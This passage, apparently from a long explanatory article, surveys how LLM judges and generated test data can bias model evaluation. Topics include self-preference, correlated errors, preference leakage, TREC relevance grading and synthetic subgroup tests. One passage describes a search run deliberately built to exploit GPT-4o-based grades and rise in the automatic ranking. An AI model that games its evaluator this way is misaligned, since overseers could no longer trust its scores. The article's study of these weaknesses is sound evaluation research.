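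Seven of the 20 models were poor judges in general, choosing the clearly better of two answers less than 80% of the time. Leaving them out doesn't change the overall result much. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves, five disfavoured themselves and two were neutral. Better models weren't reliably fairer either. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and the later V3.2 were equally good at choosing the clearly better answer, but the older version was almost neutral, at 2.4 points, while V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points.

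These results depend on whether the paired answers were equally good. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method's on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues had chosen difficult cases for this check, but some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. Claude may have scored its own answers too low, or it may have detected faults that GPT-5 and Gemini missed.

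The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues claim. They say it cancels a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it corrects mainly for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. In the baseline pairs, either answer is equally likely to be the one they count, so a preference for long answers raises the count as often as it lowers it. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them would still seem to prefer its own. This would distort a ranking as much as true self-preference would, but hiding who wrote each answer would not fix it.

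Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Long reasoning can help on verifiable tasks because the judge may find a mistake, but when two answers are equally good, there is no mistake to find.

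### When changing the writer changes little

Some generated tests give much the same ranking whichever model writes them. Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write the 13,914 short stories in *ROLECONFLICTBENCH*, which are about people with conflicting duties, such as a judge who must sign an urgent order but has promised to buy a present for a child. The evaluated model chooses which role should come first. The score measures how far its choices depart from the urgency of the two situations, with 0 for following urgency perfectly and 50 for choosing at random.

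To check for self-bias, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version and tested four models on both. Lower scores are better.

| Evaluated model | Stories by GPT-4.1 | Stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 79.3 |

All four models did worse than chance because their preferences for certain roles, mostly jobs or family roles, often outweighed the urgency of the situation. They ranked in the same order on both versions, and GPT-4.1 didn't come first even on the stories it wrote. Shin and colleagues conclude that writing the benchmark gives a model no advantage on it.

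Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-4.1 on both versions of the test, but its lead was 1.2 points on GPT-4.1's stories and 7.2 on its own. With only two versions, we can't tell whether this difference comes from self-bias or from Gemini's stories making the urgency clearer to Gemini. A six-point shift would have been enough to reverse the ranking if GPT-4.1 had really been three points better.

A model also couldn't gain marks on this test by repeating its own mistakes in an answer key, which was the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The correct answers came from urgency levels set before the model wrote each story, and human annotators agreed with those levels 98% of the time in a sample of 300 from the original version. A model could still gain an advantage from the content and style of its stories, but this affected the size of a lead, not the order of these four models.

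## Does a validator from another developer remove the circularity?

A developer can avoid having a model grade itself by using another company's model to write the reference answers. The test then marks the evaluated model's mistakes as wrong, except for those that both models make, which it still marks as correct.

Suppose the evaluated model answers 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly and the model that writes the key answers 80% correctly. They are both right on 65% of the questions and both wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match only by chance, they match a third of the time, and the evaluated model scores 65% + 5%, or 70%, which is its true accuracy. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it scores 74%. At 97%, it scores almost 80%.

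### How separate models come to share errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public web text, so a misconception common in that text can end up in all of the models. They also train models on other models' outputs. Rank1, a search model discussed below, learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. Preference training, which pushes a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly, can give models from different companies a similar tone and format. The evaluated system may also contain the judge. For example, a search engine can use GPT-4o to sort its results before a GPT-4o judge grades them.

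Developers publish little about their training data, so researchers usually measure the overlap in models' answers instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

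Whether two models came from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often their wrong answers matched. With accuracy held constant, a shared company raised the match rate by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard. On the second, it added 6.6 points, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies.

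Even without shared training, models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the official answer is wrong, two good models can also be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. These effects make the overlap weaker evidence of shared training. But a tempting wrong option raises the evaluated model's score just as much as a shared training error does. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as an answer key, and found that this overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

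### Do judges favour models that resemble them?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only the agreement beyond that:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

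The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they answered independently. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

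Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Accuracy explained part of this, but after the researchers controlled for it, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, generally lower for larger judges. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. The researchers also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges graded free text.

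The same paper compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and an unusual architecture did not seem to prevent it. If the trend has continued since early 2025, then after accounting for how often each model is wrong, two leading models from rival companies are a worse check on each other than two mediocre ones.

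### Preference leakage

A judge model can also pass its preferences to other models through training data. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the resulting student models against each other.

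The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. Its win rate with its own teacher is then 20% higher than its average of 50%. The score is the mean of this figure for the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, the same as if the students were equally good and each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins.

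Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the model that wrote the training data and the judge.

| Connection | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The preference was therefore almost as strong after a second round of training. The smaller figures for related models are encouraging, but the last one comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it may be smaller only because those models were less consistent judges.

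The results for pairs of judges from different companies are harder to interpret. Both pairs that included Gemini had high scores, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with larger Qwen students. Perhaps neither favoured its own student. Or perhaps their preferences were so similar that each favoured the other's student as much as its own, in which case a developer who trained on GPT-4o's answers would gain nothing by switching to Llama as the judge. The score can't distinguish these cases, or show whether one judge or both caused the high scores with Gemini.

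The judges could barely recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style mattered less for the Llama and Gemini pair. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

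It was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for training, and it rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher. The evaluated model's developer may not disclose where its training data came from, so someone looking for an independent judge often can't know which judges are independent.

### What does a panel add?

A common precaution is to average the scores of several judges from different companies. If *k* judges are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel reduces variance as much as

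k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges could never raise this above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error correlation of 0.391, so together they were worth only about two independent votes. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of judges matters more than their number. By the formula, two equally accurate judges are worth about 1.7 votes if their correlation is 0.16, but 1.25 if it is 0.60. In about half of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong, they saw a contradiction where there was none.

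Averaging removes none of a bias that all the judges share. If each passes nine points too many replies, so does the panel.

### Search engines graded by language models

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, have debated this problem the longest. To compare search engines, they need relevance judgments, which record how useful each document is for each query. NIST's yearly evaluation, TREC, has relied on trained assessors for decades. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) explored ways to divide the work between people and LLMs, and included a pilot test of LLM judgments.

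The main case for replacing the assessors comes from TREC's 2024 evaluation. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used UMBRELA, a tool that uses GPT-4o to grade a passage from 0 to 3. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each a set of search results from one version of a system. The queries came from recent Bing logs, which reduced the risk that GPT-4o had seen judgments for them in training.

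On the 27 queries that people judged in full, UMBRELA's ranking of the runs had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. Both rankings used nDCG@20, which rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages near the top of its first 20 results. Agreement was much lower on individual queries, with an average tau of 0.55, but many differences cancelled out across queries. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judgments for ranking runs. Involving people in part of the work didn't noticeably improve the rankings.

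Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Weak systems are easy to identify, and including them raises tau. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need a test that ranks the top systems correctly.

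Clarke's team had also submitted a run designed to exploit the automatic grades. The team collected the top results from 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences and grades. UMBRELA ranked this run 5th and people ranked it 28th. This can happen even when nobody is trying to cheat, because LLMs are good at sorting search results and ordinary developers have good reason to use them.

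Clarke and Dietz re-sorted every run by UMBRELA's grades to see what would happen if everyone used it for ranking. Human judgments showed that this consistently improved the runs, so UMBRELA was useful as part of a search engine. But UMBRELA became much worse at comparing the runs with each other. Tau between its ranking and the human one fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 runs. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order from the human ranking. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgments.

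The inflated scores are clear evidence of circularity. The changes in rank are weaker evidence, because re-sorting every run with the same grades makes the runs more alike, and people had judged only 27 queries. Two independent groups of assessors might also disagree about the top five. TREC didn't have a second group judge the same queries, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement was ordinary human variation. The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems used exactly the grades that later scored them. When Clarke's team re-sorted a baseline run with a different LLM prompt, the run rose from 9th to 4th in the human ranking and from 7th to 3rd in UMBRELA's, so the automatic grades didn't exaggerate that improvement much.

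Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested the circularity more directly by turning eight re-rankers from three families into judges. A re-ranker is a model that re-sorts the results of a search that takes less compute. Each judge graded all eight re-rankers and plain keyword search. The judges tended to give the highest scores to their own re-ranker and others in its family. The judge based on RankLLaMA-7B ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and the judge based on the 13B model reversed that order.

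Using a judge from another family didn't make the comparison fair. monoT5 is built on Google's T5 and RankLLaMA on Meta's Llama 2, but judges from each of these families ranked their own family first and the other second. They rated the third family, Rank1, far lower, sometimes hardly above keyword search. Human assessors also scored Rank1 below the other two, but well above keyword search. All three families had trained on the same collection of search data, so shared training data alone can't explain the pattern. Unlike the other two, Rank1 reasons before it answers, which may lead it to choose different passages.

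Despite this bias, the RankLLaMA-7B judge had taus of 0.79 to 0.89 with human rankings on one standard measure, across all the runs submitted to five years of TREC. Most of those runs came from other systems, so a strong preference for its own family hardly affected the overall tau.

Old human judgments can be unfair too. Assessors had not judged 15–24% of the passages in Rank1-7B's top ten, compared with 2–4% for RankLLaMA-7B. Unjudged passages normally count as irrelevant, which Meng and colleagues think made Rank1 look worse than it was. A developer testing a new kind of search engine therefore needs new human judgments, not just an old human-labelled collection.

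### How much does this bias affect rankings?

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a TREC collection with 51 human queries and 31 model-written ones, all judged by both people and GPT-4. GPT-4's grades averaged 0.28 points higher than the human grades on a scale from 0 to 3. This problem is common, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines it in four small open models.

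GPT-4 raised some systems' scores more than others. With GPT-4 as the judge, systems based on GPT models gained an extra 0.032 on mean average precision (MAP), a measure of how well a system ranks relevant passages above irrelevant ones. On nDCG, another ranking measure, the extra gain was 0.018 and not statistically significant. Systems that combined GPT and T5 models lost 0.027 on MAP, which doesn't fit a simple bias toward similar systems.

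Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias may matter less for comparing systems than for measuring their absolute performance. That seems right for systems of very different quality, but the bias of 0.032 is about as large as the gap between good re-rankers. In the human-judged collections that Meng and colleagues used, RankLLaMA-7B scored 0.027 to 0.043 higher on MAP than the smallest monoT5 model. This bias alone could therefore move a GPT-based system ahead of a rival of similar quality.

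The choice of measure also matters. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model judgments could be used to compare systems on measures that reward putting relevant documents first, but were inadequate for comparing the share of relevant documents among the first ten results.

### A Gemini judge that was strict with Gemini

A judge isn't always lenient toward models from its own family. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to grade 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic, Gemini's scores were 0.34 points higher than DeepSeek V3's on 582 responses and 0.45 points higher than a human panel's on 73 responses. The panel is weak evidence, because its five members included Keough and three of Keough's relatives.

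Gemini was stricter than the human panel on sycophancy but more lenient on truthfulness, where it rated the responses 0.51 points higher than people did. A developer who had checked the judge only on sycophancy would have expected it to be strict on truthfulness too.

A strict judge can also be unfair. All the evaluated models came from Google, so the audit can't show whether Gemini would score a rival's responses even more harshly. The judge was also one of the eight models, and it had the best average score, 1.42 against 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek's scores suggest that the judge was 0.06 points more lenient with itself than with a closely related model. With about 54 comparisons for each model, that difference could easily be chance, but an advantage of even 0.02 would have been enough to put the judge first. Keough acknowledges that the data can't settle this.

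He then had three more models, from DeepSeek, Google and Zhipu, grade 1,200 of the responses. About a third of the variation in the scores was noise rather than differences between responses, and roughly half of that noise came from the choice of judge. Taking three votes from one judge, as the audit originally did, therefore leaves much of the noise in the scores.

The panel also showed how models can agree with each other but not with people. The human raters treated flattering the user and complying with a request as nearly the same thing, and their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.71. For the four models, on larger samples, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.41. The models may have followed the instructions better than the untrained raters did, but adding another model to the panel wouldn't show whether the models or the raters were right.

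### Is circularity unavoidable?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make the strongest claim in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, arguing that when one LLM evaluates another, the justification is "circular by construction", however good the judge is. They are concerned with AI agents that ask a second model for advice and then treat its answer as an observed fact. The second model's answer is only another claim, unlike the result of a database lookup, which provides information about the world.

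The proof assumes that the system treats the agent's claims and its tools' outputs as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool's output as an observation, and lets model-written claims affect which claims it accepts. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because such a system already counts a model's opinion as evidence. The proof doesn't show that a model's opinion is inaccurate, or that every evaluation with a model judge meets the assumptions.

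The circularity is also a matter of degree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If both are wrong on 15% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, an answer they agree on is right only 89% of the time. The second model's agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, but it still raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 89%. Both models learned from records of the real world, and a model with different weaknesses can catch some of the other's mistakes.

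Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the circularity doesn't arise in a system that doesn't count model outputs as observations, and that new observations and independently validated rules can justify a claim. Human labels, delivery scans, laboratory results and checked proofs all qualify. Calibrating the judge against human labels, as in prediction-powered inference, adds the kind of observation they require and corrects for errors that the judge shares with the evaluated model, although Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that calibrating the judge can't solve the problem.

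Li and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they tested several remedies for preference leakage on comparisons labelled by people. Telling the judge to avoid the bias and paraphrasing the answers didn't help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced the difference between errors in favour of the related model and errors against it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

The outside labels have to be independent, though. In one part of the TREC study, assessors saw UMBRELA's grades before giving their own. The average per-query tau between UMBRELA and the assessors was 0.72 there, compared with 0.55 when they hadn't seen the grades. The queries were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the grades probably influenced the assessors. The assessors also never saw the passages UMBRELA had rejected, so they couldn't correct any mistakes there. People who check a judge should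 label a random sample without seeing its grades.

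## Can generated data test groups and conditions that real data lack?

A judge can only grade existing cases, and a test set may have too few of some kinds. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier that predicts which patients will develop a complication. Only 20 of the 2,000 patients in the test set are over 85, and the classifier is right about 16 of them. Its true accuracy for this age group could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The hospital already knows what happened to all 20, so better labels won't narrow this range. It needs records of more patients over 85, and a generative model can produce synthetic ones.

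### How 3S Testing works

In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) introduced 3S Testing, short for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing". The hospital would use it as follows.

1. Train a generator on all 2,000 test patients. It learns to produce complete records, including whether the complication occurred, and to produce them for a chosen age range.
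2. Generate several thousand patients over 85.
3. Run the classifier on these patients and compare its predictions with the generated outcomes.
4. Repeat this with several generators, each trained from a different random start. The estimate is their average score, and the interval extends two standard deviations on either side.

The hospital can also test how the classifier would perform on a different population. It draws ages from the population it expects to serve, and the generator fills in the rest of each record.

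Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets, mostly with CTGAN, a generator designed for tables. They treated the classifier's score on a much larger set of real records as its true score. Estimates from 3S were generally closer to the true score than estimates from the real test set, especially for small groups, and its intervals contained the true score more often than intervals from resampling the real data.

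In one comparison on US census records, the results were uneven. Each of the two smallest racial groups had only about 21 people in the test set, and 3S was off by about one point for both, whereas a direct test on 21 people has a standard error of about eight points at an accuracy of 85%. But for a group of about 190 people, 3S was off by 17.6 points, while a direct test would have had a standard error of at most 3.6. The generator had fixed settings, and tuning might have helped. Two other types of generator were off by 16 to 38 points for every group.

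For combinations of two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error was 11.9 points with 3S and 20.3 with real data. It is unclear why the error with real data was so high. Small samples cannot explain it, because the researchers left out combinations with fewer than 100 people, and random error in an accuracy measured on 100 people averages at most about four points.

The strongest result came from estimating how accurate US-trained classifiers would be on British patients. The researchers trained seven classifiers and a generator on US prostate cancer records, took a few characteristics from British patients, and generated the rest. The 3S accuracy estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted US test set and 18.0 for US patients resampled to match the British ones. 3S also ranked the classifiers correctly.

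This works only if the other characteristics and the outcomes depend on the matched ones in the same way in both countries. That assumption failed when the researchers matched just one characteristic. They had also rebalanced both datasets so that half the patients had died, so the target data didn't reflect an ordinary British patient population.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Generating 10,000 patients over 85 doesn't give the hospital as much information as 10,000 real patients would. If the generator copied the 20 real patients at random, the classifier would score about 80% on the copies, with a confidence interval of less than one point on either side. That interval would be far too narrow, because the hospital would still have observed only 20 people.

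A real gain has to come from information outside the group. The other 1,980 patients show how blood pressure, kidney function and complications are related. A generator can learn these relationships from all 2,000 patients and then use the 20 oldest to learn how their age group differs. If the difference is simple, 20 patients may be enough to learn it.

Hospitals test age groups separately because patterns that hold in most patients may not hold in every group. Suppose an infection that causes fever in most patients often causes only confusion in the very old. A generator that has seen few such cases may give its generated 90-year-olds a fever. A classifier that relies on fever will then do well on them but miss the infection in many real patients of that age, and the hospital will not learn of the fault from the test.

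The repeated runs may not reveal this either, because all the generators learn from the same 20 patients. If those patients are unusual, the generators can all produce similar wrong estimates. The 3S intervals did widen to between 10 and 20 points when a group had fewer than ten real cases, and van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data then.

Information can also come from outside the developer's own data. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, describe an image generator trained on external collections, including unlabelled images from the place where a classifier would be used. Adding the generated images to the classifier's training data made it more consistent across demographic groups. Kulynych and colleagues argue that a generator trained only on the developer's own data can't add new information about a population that the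 data doesn't cover.

### A limit that more cases can't remove

The harm from an imperfect generator has a simple upper limit. Let P be the distribution of real cases in the group, Q the distribution of generated ones, and L a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

|E_Q[L] − E_P[L]| ≤ TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between an event's probability under P and under Q. If the distance is 0.05, the two distributions share 95% of their probability. The classifier has the same average loss on the shared part. On the remaining 5%, the average loss can differ by at most 1, so the overall average can differ by at most 0.05, or five points.

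For example, suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 80%, and the generator replaces 5% of the patients, all of whom the classifier gets right, with patients the classifier gets wrong. The measured accuracy is then 75%, apart from random error. With a million generated patients, the confidence interval around 75% would be tiny and exclude the true 80%.

Five points is the worst case. The generator's mistakes may partly cancel out or concern details that don't affect the classifier. But the hospital can't easily measure the distance. If 5% of real patients over 85 are of a type the generator never produces, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them 36% of the time.

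A good match for the whole population is also weak evidence of a good match for a small group. If the generator is completely wrong about the 1% of patients who are over 85 but perfect for everyone else, the overall distance is only 0.01. In the census comparison, CTGAN matched the real data as a whole better than the other two generators, but was still 17.6 points off for one group.

### Tests on medical records and scans

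Later researchers have applied the idea to more complex medical data. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) uses a sensible design to check whether generation helps. The researchers set aside 80% of a group's real records to measure true performance and use the other 20% to imitate the small sample that a hospital might have. They then compare the error in performance estimates from the small real sample with the error in estimates from a large generated one.

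*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares a classifier's results on 16,761 real image slices and the same number of generated ones with the same demographic mix. Accuracy was 99.60% on the real slices and 98.69% on the generated ones.

Although the gap was only 0.9 points, the classifier made more than three times as many mistakes on the generated slices. The generated set would be adequate for confirming that the classifier works well, but not for estimating how many patients it will misdiagnose. Precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and two other measures that depend on the decision threshold differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. How well the generated images worked for a demographic group depended on the group's size.

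### Estimating the true error

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, take a more cautious approach. Their method, OSYN, gives a lower bound on a model's error rate, a figure that the true rate should exceed with a chosen probability. It divides all possible cases into regions, with one real test case at the centre of each. The generator produces many cases in each region, and OSYN keeps those with the highest values of

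ℓ(u) − |ℓ(u) − ℓ(s)|.

Here *u* is a generated case, *s* is the real case in the same region, and ℓ is 1 if the model is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right.

If the model is right about the real case, this expression is 0. If the model is wrong about the real case, the expression is 1 when the model is also wrong about the generated case and −1 when the model is right about it. The highest possible average is therefore the error rate on the real cases, with each case weighted by the share of generated cases in its region. OSYN then lowers this figure to allow for chance. So the generator mainly affects how much weight each real case gets, and a poor generator distorts the result only to a limited extent.

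The experiments fit this explanation. Across three datasets and eight classifiers, the bound never exceeded the true error rate and was at most 4.5 points below it. On records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, the true error rates were 9% to 12%. OSYN's bounds were 8% to 12%, while the plain error rates on generated customers were 18% to 24%.

In these tests, however, the generator had learned from the same large set of real records used to measure the true error rate. For the bank, this set contained more than 30,000 labelled customers, and a developer who had them could test on them directly. When Hoang Thanh and colleagues trained generators on only the 500 test cases, the plain error rates on generated customers rose to between 35% and 48%, although the true rates were about 10%. OSYN's bounds stayed between 7% and 9%.

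The proof of the bound assumes that the real cases are a random sample and that generated cases fall into each region as often as real ones would. In the main experiments, the researchers deliberately broke the first assumption by drawing 200 of the 500 test cases (40%) from the rarer class, which made up only 11.7% of the bank's customers. OSYN coped with this skewed sample in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

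A developer who knows the true share of each class could correct much of the skew by weighting the 500 real cases, without a generator. Hoang Thanh and colleagues didn't test this simpler method. Their advice on choosing OSYN's settings also comes from a search that used the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't know.

### Checking the generator needs real data

A developer who relies on generated cases has to check whether they resemble real ones, but may have too few real ones to do so. Kulynych and colleagues, writing about training data, call this a circular dependency. A hospital may add synthetic patients to its training set because it has too few real ones from some population, but it needs a representative test set from that population to learn whether the addition helped, and it may not have enough real patients to build one.

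Their analysis does not cover the use of simulated data to evaluate models, where the problem is worse. A model may need thousands of cases for training but only a few hundred for testing, so a hospital with too little data to train a model can still have enough to test one. But when the generated cases are the test set, the real cases needed to check them could usually test the classifier directly.

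Generated tests can still be useful. A hospital can check a generator once against a good real sample and then use it to test many versions of a classifier, though a new version may rely on details that earlier ones ignored. It can also treat a large group as if it were small, as in the time-series study, and see whether the generated data reproduces the known result. Success would be some evidence that the method works for groups that really are small. That evidence is weakest for groups that differ most from the rest, for the same reason that borrowing information from other patients can fail.

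A small but representative sample can also improve the generator. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Choi and colleagues that uses such a sample to reweight a large, biased dataset while training the generator. Without such a correction, a generator that accurately reproduces its data also reproduces the shortage of some groups. The same review warns that ordinary confidence intervals are badly wrong when analysts treat generated records as real, because the calculation ignores uncertainty about the generator.

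Prediction-powered inference can't help with the hospital's 20 patients, because it corrects grades and not inputs.

### Images that make a classifier fail

One clear photograph of a pizza that a classifier labels as a teddy bear is enough for a developer who is only looking for failures. The developer only has to know that the image is recognisable and what the correct label is.

Many test generators for image classifiers start with a labeled image, such as a handwritten 5, and alter it until the classifier gives a different answer. The new answer counts as a failure on the assumption that the image still shows a 5. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested that assumption with five generators and 220 crowdworkers. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels.

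Automatic checks judged 84% of the images valid and agreed with people 78% of the time. But on photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit, averaged across the five generators.

Sinvad, a generator that alters a compressed version of an image and then reconstructs it, was one of the two worst. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In one image, the 5 had become a clear 1. If the classifier answered "1", the test would count that correct answer as a failure.

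The automatic checks couldn't detect this because they tested only whether an image resembled the training images, and a clear 1 resembles them. For photographs of pizza, the checks accepted every image, including some that people saw as meaningless patchworks. Even the human figures may be optimistic, because two people judged each image and Riccio and Tonella discarded those on which they disagreed about validity. Among the house numbers, they discarded roughly a quarter to a third of the images for this reason.

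Making small edits to a real image is often safer. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, kept the original label in 99% of valid handwritten digits and 95% of valid pizza photographs. On house numbers, it did so in only 50%, perhaps because the originals are small and blurred. Current image editors can follow a written instruction to make much larger changes, such as covering a street in snow, so someone still has to check the label. Checking a medical scan may take a specialist, because a small change in texture can alter the diagnosis.

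### Do better image generators solve the problem?

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator with the same search method. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) compress images and reconstruct them. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image step by step.

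For each generator and task, the search started from up to 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. It made random changes to the generator's input, kept the versions that brought the classifier closest to a mistake, and repeated this up to 250 times. People then judged whether the apparent failures were valid images that still had the original label. The table shows how many they confirmed when the search used the larger of two step sizes.

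| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most confirmed failures for photographs, but the fewest for digits. It was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now old. Current models make much more convincing pictures, which should reduce the number of images that people reject as unrecognisable. They may not help as much with images that no longer match their labels, because the search rewards any change that alters the classifier's answer, and turning a 5 into a 6 is a very effective way to do that.

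The diffusion model's results for teddy bears and pizzas may also make it look better than it is, because Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on each of those two classes, while the GAN had to handle a much wider range of images. The diffusion model was also much slower, which matters because a search needs thousands of images. It took almost two seconds to generate each teddy bear or pizza image, while the GAN took about a fiftieth of a second per image.

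None of these counts estimates how often a classifier fails in use. With the larger step size, the search found an apparent failure for nearly every starting image because it kept changing the image until the classifier gave a different answer. Even confirmed failures may involve images that a camera would rarely produce, but they can still help a developer decide which real cases to collect. If a classifier keeps failing on generated scans that show a pacemaker, the hospital can look for real scans with pacemakers and test the classifier on those.

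## Can simulated users and environments replace real trials?

A classifier's answer about one patient doesn't affect the next patient's record, so a hospital can prepare all its test records in advance. Nubank's assistant can't be tested this way, because each customer message depends on what the assistant has just said. If it asks a customer to confirm her address, she may confirm it, correct it or ask for a human. A fixed list of customer messages would soon contain replies to questions the assistant never asked. A robot has the same problem, because each movement changes what its cameras record. The validator model therefore has to write the customer's next message or generate the next camera image after each step.

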